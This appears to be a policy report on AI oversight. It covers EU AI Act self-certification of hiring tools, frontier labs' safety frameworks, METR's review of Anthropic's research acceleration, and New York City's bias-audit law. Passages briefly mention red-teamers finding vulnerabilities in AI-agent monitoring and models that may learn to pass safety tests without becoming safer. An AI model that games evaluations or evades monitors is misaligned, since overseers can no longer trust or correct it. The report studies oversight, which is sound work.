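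An employer can tell from the CE mark whether an outside body assessed a product. If a notified body did, its identification number follows the mark, but the mark on the CV tool would have no number.

The developer must also register the tool in the public EU database and include its declaration and instructions. The instructions must describe how the tool performs for specific groups "when appropriate", so the public may see some group results. But the Act does not require selection rates by sex or race. The full technical file stays with the company unless an authority asks for it.

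The employer has its own duties, such as following the instructions and assigning people to oversee the tool. But a private employer generally does not have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights before using it. A bank that uses AI to score individual borrowers must make that assessment, but it does so itself.

An employer becomes the provider if it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants and the chatbot was not sold for high-risk uses. This changes the chatbot's intended purpose, so the employer takes on the developer's duties, including the conformity assessment, which few human resources departments could do well.

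### Who decides what is acceptable

Article 9 requires safeguards that leave a residual risk "judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify who makes that judgement. Under internal control, the developer must decide first, and an authority may disagree later. Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised this problem about the draft Act. Article 9 also does not require the developer to consult regulators or the people affected.

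The duty to reduce risk "as far as technically feasible" is difficult to apply to discrimination, although it seems to limit the developer's discretion. The developer of the CV tool could close the gap between men and women completely by choosing applicants at random within each group. That is technically feasible but would make the tool useless. Applying the duty sensibly means weighing the gap against the tool's usefulness, which again requires someone to decide how much inequality is tolerable.

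Harmonised standards are supposed to make such duties more precise. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Standards could settle questions such as how many applications a test needs, how to handle missing data and which results to record.

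Standards cannot settle what equal treatment means. Suppose that recruiters approved 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and that a tool reproduces all of those decisions. Measured against them, the tool is equally accurate for both sexes, so it passes a standard based on equal accuracy. But its impact ratio is 30/50 = 0.6, so it fails a standard that requires similar selection rates. Applying the first standard means accepting the recruiters' decisions as correct, while applying the second allows for the possibility that they were unfair. Statistics alone cannot show which standard is right, because that depends on whether the recruiters had good reasons for their choices.

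Under EU discrimination law, an apparently neutral practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. A court decides this from the facts of the job and the available alternatives. A standard could give the court better evidence by requiring the developer to report both accuracy and selection rates and to explain any gap between groups. But a technical committee that set 0.8 or 0.9 as the limit would be making a political choice, and a tool that met the limit could still discriminate unlawfully.

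### An attempt at self-certification

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) shows how much a careful self-assessment can find and how much it leaves the assessor to decide. The researchers assessed software that recognises emotions from faces, of the kind an art installation uses to change the course of a film according to the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that works like a detailed questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthy AI. For lack of time, they assessed only reliability and fairness, leaving out other aspects with a similar level of risk.

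The researchers first rebuilt the original model because its developers no longer maintained it. The rebuilt version chose the correct emotion out of four in 54% of cases, but its average confidence was about 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. The original documentation reported accuracy but not confidence, so reading it would not have revealed this low confidence.

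The data had no labels for race, sex or age, so the researchers could not test for fairness. They added labels using software that estimates these traits from a face, added another set of photographs and built a larger model. They then completed the catalogue again.

| Measure | Result for the improved model | Researchers' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% | Passed, with a minimum of 60% |
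| Average confidence | 78.7% | Passed |
| Gap between women and men | 3.56 percentage points | Acceptable |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points | Acceptable |
| Accuracy for people over 70 | 45.61% | Known limitation, not fixed |

The assessment helped Autischer and colleagues find faults that they would otherwise have missed. They repaired several of them and published their code. This supports the case for making developers test their own systems. The size of the improvement is less certain, because they tested the old and new models on different collections of images. If the 79% confidence figure is an average over all the test images, the model is overconfident, because it was right only 68% of the time.

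The conclusions on fairness depend heavily on the researchers' own choices. They gave no legal or statistical reason for accepting a racial gap of 7.85 points. Accuracy for people over 70 was at least 22 points lower than for every younger group and well below the 60% minimum, but the researchers applied that minimum only to the overall average. They said they could not find more photographs of older people, who were not the installation's main audience, and that the problem would have to be solved for other uses. That may be reasonable for an art installation, but a company selling the same model for another purpose could give the same explanation, and under internal control nobody would have to approve it.

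The study acknowledges that it could not establish that the system complied with the AI Act. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and completing it is not the legal procedure. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics, so while the relevant standards were missing, Article 43 would have required a notified body to assess the system and would not have allowed the developer to use internal control. A CV tool with the same gaps in accuracy would not have needed a notified body.

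### Why the Act relies on developers

One argument for internal control is that outside assessment takes time and money. The developer would have to pay again after every substantial modification, since each one requires a new conformity assessment, and software changes far more often than a lift or a pacemaker. The burden would be heaviest for small developers. Critics reply that a biased tool does harm too, and that this harm falls on rejected applicants instead of the developer. The Act also lets developers plan some changes in advance and include them in the first assessment, which would reduce the number of repeat assessments.

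A second argument is that few organisations are qualified to assess these systems. According to the Act's preamble, outside assessment of stand-alone systems is limited, at least for an initial period, because existing certifiers mostly have experience with product safety. A certifier that can test whether a machine injures its operator may know little about job discrimination. If qualified certifiers did not exist or had long queues, requiring their approval would amount to a temporary ban.

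Outside assessors are in short supply even for the systems that need them. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment systems as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. For the time being, it lets bodies already approved under product laws assess the AI in those products, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. It also introduces a single application for bodies that need designation under both the AI Act and product laws.

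Critics can answer that the shortage will continue as long as the law creates no demand. The Omnibus lists codes that define what a notified body may assess. These cover AI in regulated products and three kinds of biometric system, but not hiring or credit. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, and must consider the capacity of notified bodies when it does so. But until the Commission acts, certifiers have little reason to hire experts in employment discrimination. Announcing the requirement several years ahead, and starting with the most widely used hiring tools, could solve this problem.

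The third argument is that the standards are immature. Without agreed criteria, an assessor may judge similar companies differently or only check that their paperwork is complete. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the others were still in development. A quality management standard can improve how a company organises its checks, but neither the company nor an assessor can use it to decide whether a gap of eight points is too large.

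This is the weakest of the three arguments, because developers need criteria as much as certifiers do. The Act also treats missing standards inconsistently. They make a notified body compulsory in biometrics, presumably because the developer's own judgement is then less reliable, but make no difference in hiring. The shortage of qualified assessors is a better reason for the present arrangement, but it justifies delaying outside review, not exempting developers permanently.

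### What the Omnibus changed

The high-risk duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Omnibus, published in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Legislators blamed the delay on late standards and guidance and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Omnibus also added bans on certain AI systems that create sexual images.

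The delay will have effects after 2027, because the Act mostly exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties begin. If a developer starts selling its CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Most commercial software changes often, so many tools will probably lose the exemption in time, but the developer will be the first to decide whether a change is significant. The exemption may also discourage improvements, because a developer that redesigns an old tool to reduce bias could become subject to the full set of duties.

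The Omnibus also makes it easier to look for bias. A company must know or estimate applicants' ethnicity to compare results for different ethnic groups. EU data protection law places special restrictions on using data about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. The original AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use this specially protected data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models. An employer could therefore check how a CV tool treats applicants from ethnic minorities, even if the developer has already tested it.

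A company may use the extension only if synthetic or anonymised data are inadequate for the purpose. It must protect the personal data, limit access to them and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Other parties may not receive or access the data, which protects applicants' privacy but could make it harder for an independent auditor to repeat the test. The extension permits this testing but does not require it, so an employer that prefers not to know how its tool treats minorities may choose not to test. This is the incentive problem that Coglianese and Lazer described.

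The Omnibus also makes the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, the sole supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a large AI company sold a CV tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a small software firm built on that model. Employers using either tool would normally remain under national supervision.

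The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to systems, make a company's promises legally binding and impose daily penalties until the company complies. It must also publish its decisions on violations. If a system it supervises needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and appoints a notified body to do it, but the developer pays. The Omnibus calls for "adequate resources" for the Office but does not specify a budget or number of staff.

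### Enforcement after sale

Nobody outside the company has to check a hiring tool before sale, so the regime depends on oversight afterwards. The developer must monitor the tool and report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination can therefore qualify. But as in Colorado, the developer can report discrimination only if it notices the pattern and recognises it as a breach.

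National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, investigate and order a tool off the market. They can also challenge a developer's claim that its system is exempt. The Omnibus confirms that bodies enforcing discrimination law can obtain documents through these authorities when they need them for their work. This is an advantage over a purely private plan, because an equality body that receives several complaints about one tool could see how the developer tested it. How well this oversight works depends heavily on whether the authorities have staff who can understand the file, and many countries were late in appointing the authorities.

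A developer that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extends this concession to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

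The concession makes a large difference to specialist software firms. A developer with a turnover of €20 million would face a maximum fine of €600,000. If authorities caught one offender in ten, its expected fine would be no more than €60,000, which could easily be less than the cost of proper testing and retraining. An order to withdraw its only product would be a much greater threat, but only if the firm believed an authority might examine it.

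Before 2 December 2027, no authority can use these powers against the developer of a hiring tool for breaching the high-risk duties. Until then, there will be no data on how many biased tools pass internal control, how often authorities ask for a technical file or how often they disagree with a developer about what is acceptable.

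## Frontier AI companies' own safety frameworks and the outsiders who check them

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a CV tool assesses itself against requirements that legislators wrote. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI, wrote their own requirements before legislators did. Their safety frameworks deal with a different kind of harm, from models that could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out large cyberattacks or escape human control. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists frameworks from companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

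### How a framework works

The frameworks use different vocabularies, but most follow similar steps:

1. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping a person with basic scientific training to make a known biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold, which may be a test score or a description in words, above which it will treat a model as dangerous.
3. It chooses safeguards for models above the threshold. For biological weapons, these might include filters that block certain questions and tighter security to stop thieves from copying the model.
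4. It tests each new model, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and decides whether the safeguards leave an acceptable residual risk.

The last step can involve a lot of judgement. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because such AI might improve faster than anyone can make it safe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the threshold's two conditions under the policy that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, caused the change. Two honest people with the same data could disagree about what counts as "sustained", "expected" or "plausible".

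Google DeepMind defines its own thresholds. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, notes that the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon lists the thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". Because each company wrote its own definitions, readers can't use such announcements to compare how much AI has sped up research at each company.

### What three laws add

California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), New York's RAISE Act (2025) and the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) all build on these frameworks. The two state laws place their main duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

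| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet duties in the AI Act |
| Framework | The company writes, publishes and must follow it | Much the same | The company writes it, follows it and gives it to the AI Office |
| Outside evaluation | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Compulsory for signatories, with exceptions |
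| Reports of serious incidents | Usually within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes a company's public promises legally binding. This resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency has to approve the framework. A company can therefore be fined for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. The law also requires the company to describe how it uses outside evaluators, but a company could comply by saying it makes little use of them.

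New York's law closely follows California's but creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office could help the state build expertise, which matters more for a framework full of technical judgements than for a law about notices.

The EU code goes furthest on outside review. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model already assessed, or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator after a proper search. The company chooses the evaluator, who has no power to block the model. The European Commission has that power, and its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. Companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did, must show in another way that they meet the AI Act's duties.

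The EU can fine large companies far more than California can. For a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is $300 million, or 3%. The California fine alone would rarely make it worthwhile to delay a profitable model, though the publicity might.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR carried out a review at Anthropic in autumn 2026 that neither state law required. Anthropic publishes periodic risk reports and had already invited METR to comment on several. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, its framing and the lack of detail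 in its questions.

In August, Anthropic published another report, in which it conceded that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, which it did not tell readers of the public report. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

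METR's staff worked on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models itself, but it did see their benchmark scores.

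Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Given the internal models' scores, a lasting acceleration looked much more likely.

METR's estimates compare recent progress with an earlier period, mostly March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
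|---|---|
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The threshold of two falls in the middle of these ranges. The baseline also matters, because Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, while METR used a fixed period that may have been slow for Anthropic. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level. Whether that meets the threshold depends on how one reads "plausibly".

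In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, explains why this could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. Part of the progress comes from computing power, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by roughly the square of that figure, or four to nine times. As easy ideas run out, it must speed up by perhaps ten times.

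Outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Cotra writes that the removed material included METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI, and Mowshowitz writes that it included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

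The explanation is plausible, since a safety report that helped competitors accelerate would defeat its own purpose. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell whether Anthropic removed a given passage for safety or commercial reasons.

### The company changes its position

METR also published a separate review of the August report and found that the report had understated the acceleration. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a rate of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

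METR published both documents on 5 November. That week, Anthropic warned investors in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it announced in a second amendment that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before that announcement, Anthropic had concluded in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

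The two statements are consistent because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration. The policy also left Anthropic free to announce that it had met its threshold without accepting that its July models had crossed it, and Anthropic alone chose the date. METR's review may have sped up the decision, but Anthropic had held much of the same data, and some of the same doubts, since August.

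### What an invited reviewer cannot compel

METR's work improved public knowledge by exposing the gap between the private and public versions of a risk estimate and by identifying weak evidence that Anthropic's staff had accepted. In March 2026, METR also reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had discovered several new vulnerabilities.

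All of this depended on Anthropic's consent. METR could disclose that a redaction affected its findings but could not publish the redacted material. It could not delay a model, force Anthropic to invite it back, or make a less willing company share its files. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the evidence without the company's consent.

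Anthropic does not pay METR, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should not hold equity in the company, and announces that METR staff now have access similar to that of employees. Yet METR still depends on companies' goodwill for access, and experiments with pollution auditors suggest that who chooses and pays a reviewer affects what the reviewer reports. METR's published criticisms are reassuring, but a less confident evaluator might soften its findings to keep its access.

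Companies can also miss failures that outsiders have not thought to look for. A blog post on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes how Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but the safeguard was not fully working for those eleven months.

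### The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals

An evaluator with access to documents still needs staff who can explain them and point out what is missing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

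The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes briefing an evaluator may still disclose something that the company's rules forbid. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages, the rules and the investigation's findings. The dismissals do not appear to have ended OpenAI's work with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's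 internal monitoring.

Even a justified dismissal could make other employees more cautious if they do not know what they may tell evaluators. SB 53 would probably not reassure them. It protects certain staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law to public authorities or to people with authority inside the company, but an invited evaluator is neither. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators would help both sides. So would a right to speak to a regulator when the company objects, which only the state can create.

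### When the government stops a model

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a frontier model without a dedicated licensing law. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

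*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that the result is licensing in practice. A company doesn't formally need permission to release a model, but if it knows the government can remove the model the next day, it has a strong reason to submit the model first and accept the conditions. The opposing argument is that a company can still decline to take part, and that one order against one developer is not a system.

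Lawfare's description fits the incentives better than the official one. Still, a conventional licensing system would tell companies which standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. The government had the power that METR lacked, but outsiders could not tell whether it was using that power to reduce danger, to gain leverage over a company or for some other reason.

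### Developer discretion or mandatory review

Developers argue that they understand their models better than any official does. METR's experience partly supports this, because it needed Anthropic's researchers to explain what the internal figures meant. But METR also found errors in Anthropic's survey that those researchers had missed or tolerated, despite knowing the systems well.

The speed of AI progress is a better argument for giving companies discretion. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the length of tasks, largely in software, that AI can complete half the time doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued for the two years a legislature might need to write a detailed rule, the length would increase roughly a hundredfold. A statute that fixed today's tests would soon be useless. This is a reason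 to let a regulator update the tests, but not necessarily to leave them to the company. Rapid progress also makes slow or reluctant disclosure more dangerous.

Some evidence should stay secret because publishing it would help criminals or reckless competitors. Companies can still show it to a regulator in confidence, as banks do with their examiners. Signatories to the EU code already agree to send detailed safety reports to the AI Office.

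Mandatory review would also cover companies that never invite outside reviewers. Anthropic says that signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a company can interpret an inconvenient pledge narrowly. A regulator could demand the same evidence from every developer and decide which redactions were justified.

The main difficulty is that reviewers may not know what to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Without such methods, a compulsory audit could be expensive and produce only opinions, and a regulator with few experts would tend to accept the company's. For now, the case for requiring access to evidence is stronger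 than the case for requiring a passing result.

### Why rare harms are harder to judge

Each use of the hiring tool produces evidence of any discrimination. After 1,000 men and 1,000 women have applied, an auditor can estimate the gap between their selection rates to within about four percentage points. People can then agree on the size of the gap, though they may disagree about whether it is justified.

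A good record is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. If a model had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, its developer could still truthfully report a clean record nine times out of ten. Showing from the record alone, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. Running many copies at once would not solve the problem, because they share the same faults and the developer replaces the model within months.

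Evaluators must therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can complete dangerous tasks and whether its safeguards withstand attack. This evidence is weakening as models improve. Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong models, according to the blog post on its August report. Cotra adds that when a model does well on tests of its behaviour, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass.

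Penalties also work less well for frontier AI than for hiring. A court can order an employer to compensate rejected applicants, but no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a fine would not undo it. This makes the power to stop a model before release more valuable than it is in hiring. But whoever holds that power must decide on weaker evidence, and will sometimes block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one.

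A regulator could still measure some parts of the problem by counting near misses, checking whether a filter was switched on and recording how many attacks got past it. It could also require the company to state in advance which result would make it delay a release. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one proves less, because the next attacker may have more time or a better idea.

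## New York City's hiring law: a compulsory audit by an outside firm

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access, but New York City has made outside review compulsory for a much more ordinary kind of AI. Under the city's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may not use certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), it was the first place in the world to require such audits of commercial algorithms. Researchers and state officials have since examined both the audits and the city's enforcement, so there is more evidence about this law than about Colorado's or the EU's.

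### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". These use machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in screening candidates. This includes tools used only for initial screening, even if people make the final choice. The law does not cover a tool that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied, according to guidance in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023).

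An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- Each year, it must ensure that an independent auditor calculates how the tool's results differ by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these.
- It must publish a summary on its website, with the number of applicants and the impact ratio for each group, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.
- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. For job applicants, a general notice on its careers page is enough.

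Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but Wright and colleagues note that the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in pollution audits, and the city does not approve auditors. Most employers lease their tools, and a vendor can commission one audit for many customers, but only the employer is liable if nobody audits the tool.

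For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor compares selection rates, as in the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women. The city's rules include a made-up example audit with 2,571 applicants and 23 impact ratios, only one of which is below 0.8. In that case, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 white men, so the ratio is 0.41/0.52 = 0.79. If it had selected one more of these women, the ratio would have been 0.90. The auditor could also have left these women out, because the rules allow this for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids publishing very unreliable figures, but the smallest groups may never appear in an audit.

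Local Law 144 sets no passing score and does not require employers to act on the audit's results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that checks whether the required audit exists, does not enforce them. It refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

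### How an employer can avoid the audit

Under the agency's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

Suppose two employers lease the same tool to decide whom to interview. One needs an audit because it gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, and experience and a recruiter's rating 30% each. The other gives the score 30% and the other two criteria 35% each, so it doesn't need an audit, although a low score could still keep many applicants from getting an interview. Many recruiters probably don't use fixed weights. They see the score, read the CV and form an impression, and the employer then has to decide which of these mattered most.

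The Center for Democracy & Technology's *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022) objected that the draft definition was narrower than the one in the statute. The final rule is open to the same objection, since a score that makes up 30% of a decision arguably assists it substantially. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying shaped the definition.

The employer makes this judgement first and does not have to report it to the city. New York has no register of exempt systems like the EU's, and no presumption of influence like the one in Colorado's October draft. An employer can therefore avoid the audit by describing its hiring process differently, without changing the tool or telling anyone.

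### A search of 391 employers' websites

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices as if they were applying for jobs. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 (5%) had posted an audit report and 13 (3%) a notice.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer with no audit that the students could find might not use a covered tool, or might believe that it doesn't. It might not know about the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it chose not to publish, or that it posted somewhere the students didn't find. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

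Nearly all the impact ratios in the published audits were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because employers with bad results had the most reason to keep them private. A rejected applicant or a federal agency could use a low ratio to help bring a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than a fine for publishing nothing. An employer that never commissions an audit avoids creating evidence that could be used against it.

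### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to find every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports covering 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, although more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law does not cover all of this software, so the gap does not measure violations.

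The city had no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audits from 2023. In 86% of audits, they could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires employers to publish it.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with nearly all ratios being above 0.8, because each audit can contain many ratios. If 4% of ratios were low, an audit with 23 ratios, like the city's example, would contain about one low ratio on average. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing all men with all women. This supports the city's decision to require these breakdowns.

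The quality of the data is a more serious problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers could not tell what the rest used. The rules allow test data if there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but they do not specify how to create it. At least one audit used a random number generator to score the applicants. With enough applicants, random scores give every group about the same result, however biased the real tool is. Another audit used test data that produced identical selection rates for every group.

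Even real records can conceal what happens at a particular employer, because an auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool. The figures below are invented:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 300 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.60 |
| All other employers | 2,700 of 9,000 | 2,700 of 9,000 | 1.00 |
| Combined audit | 3,000 of 10,000 | 2,880 of 10,000 | 0.96 |

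The first employer could publish the combined ratio of 0.96 and comply with the law. An employer using a tool for the first time can rely on an audit that contains none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some reports posted by different companies appeared to contain the same results.

For tools that score applicants, audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but employers rarely interview exactly half the applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The audit would report a ratio for women of 0.48/0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and eight of them are men, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.02/0.08 = 0.25, which the audit would not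 include.

Some auditors and vendors nevertheless made broad claims about their results. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were free from the influence of any bias, which an audit of selection rates could not establish even with complete data.

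### How missing data can change the result

In 83% of the audits, data on race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. The auditor must report how many applicants lack this data but leaves them out of the impact ratios, and the rules forbid guessing their race or sex.

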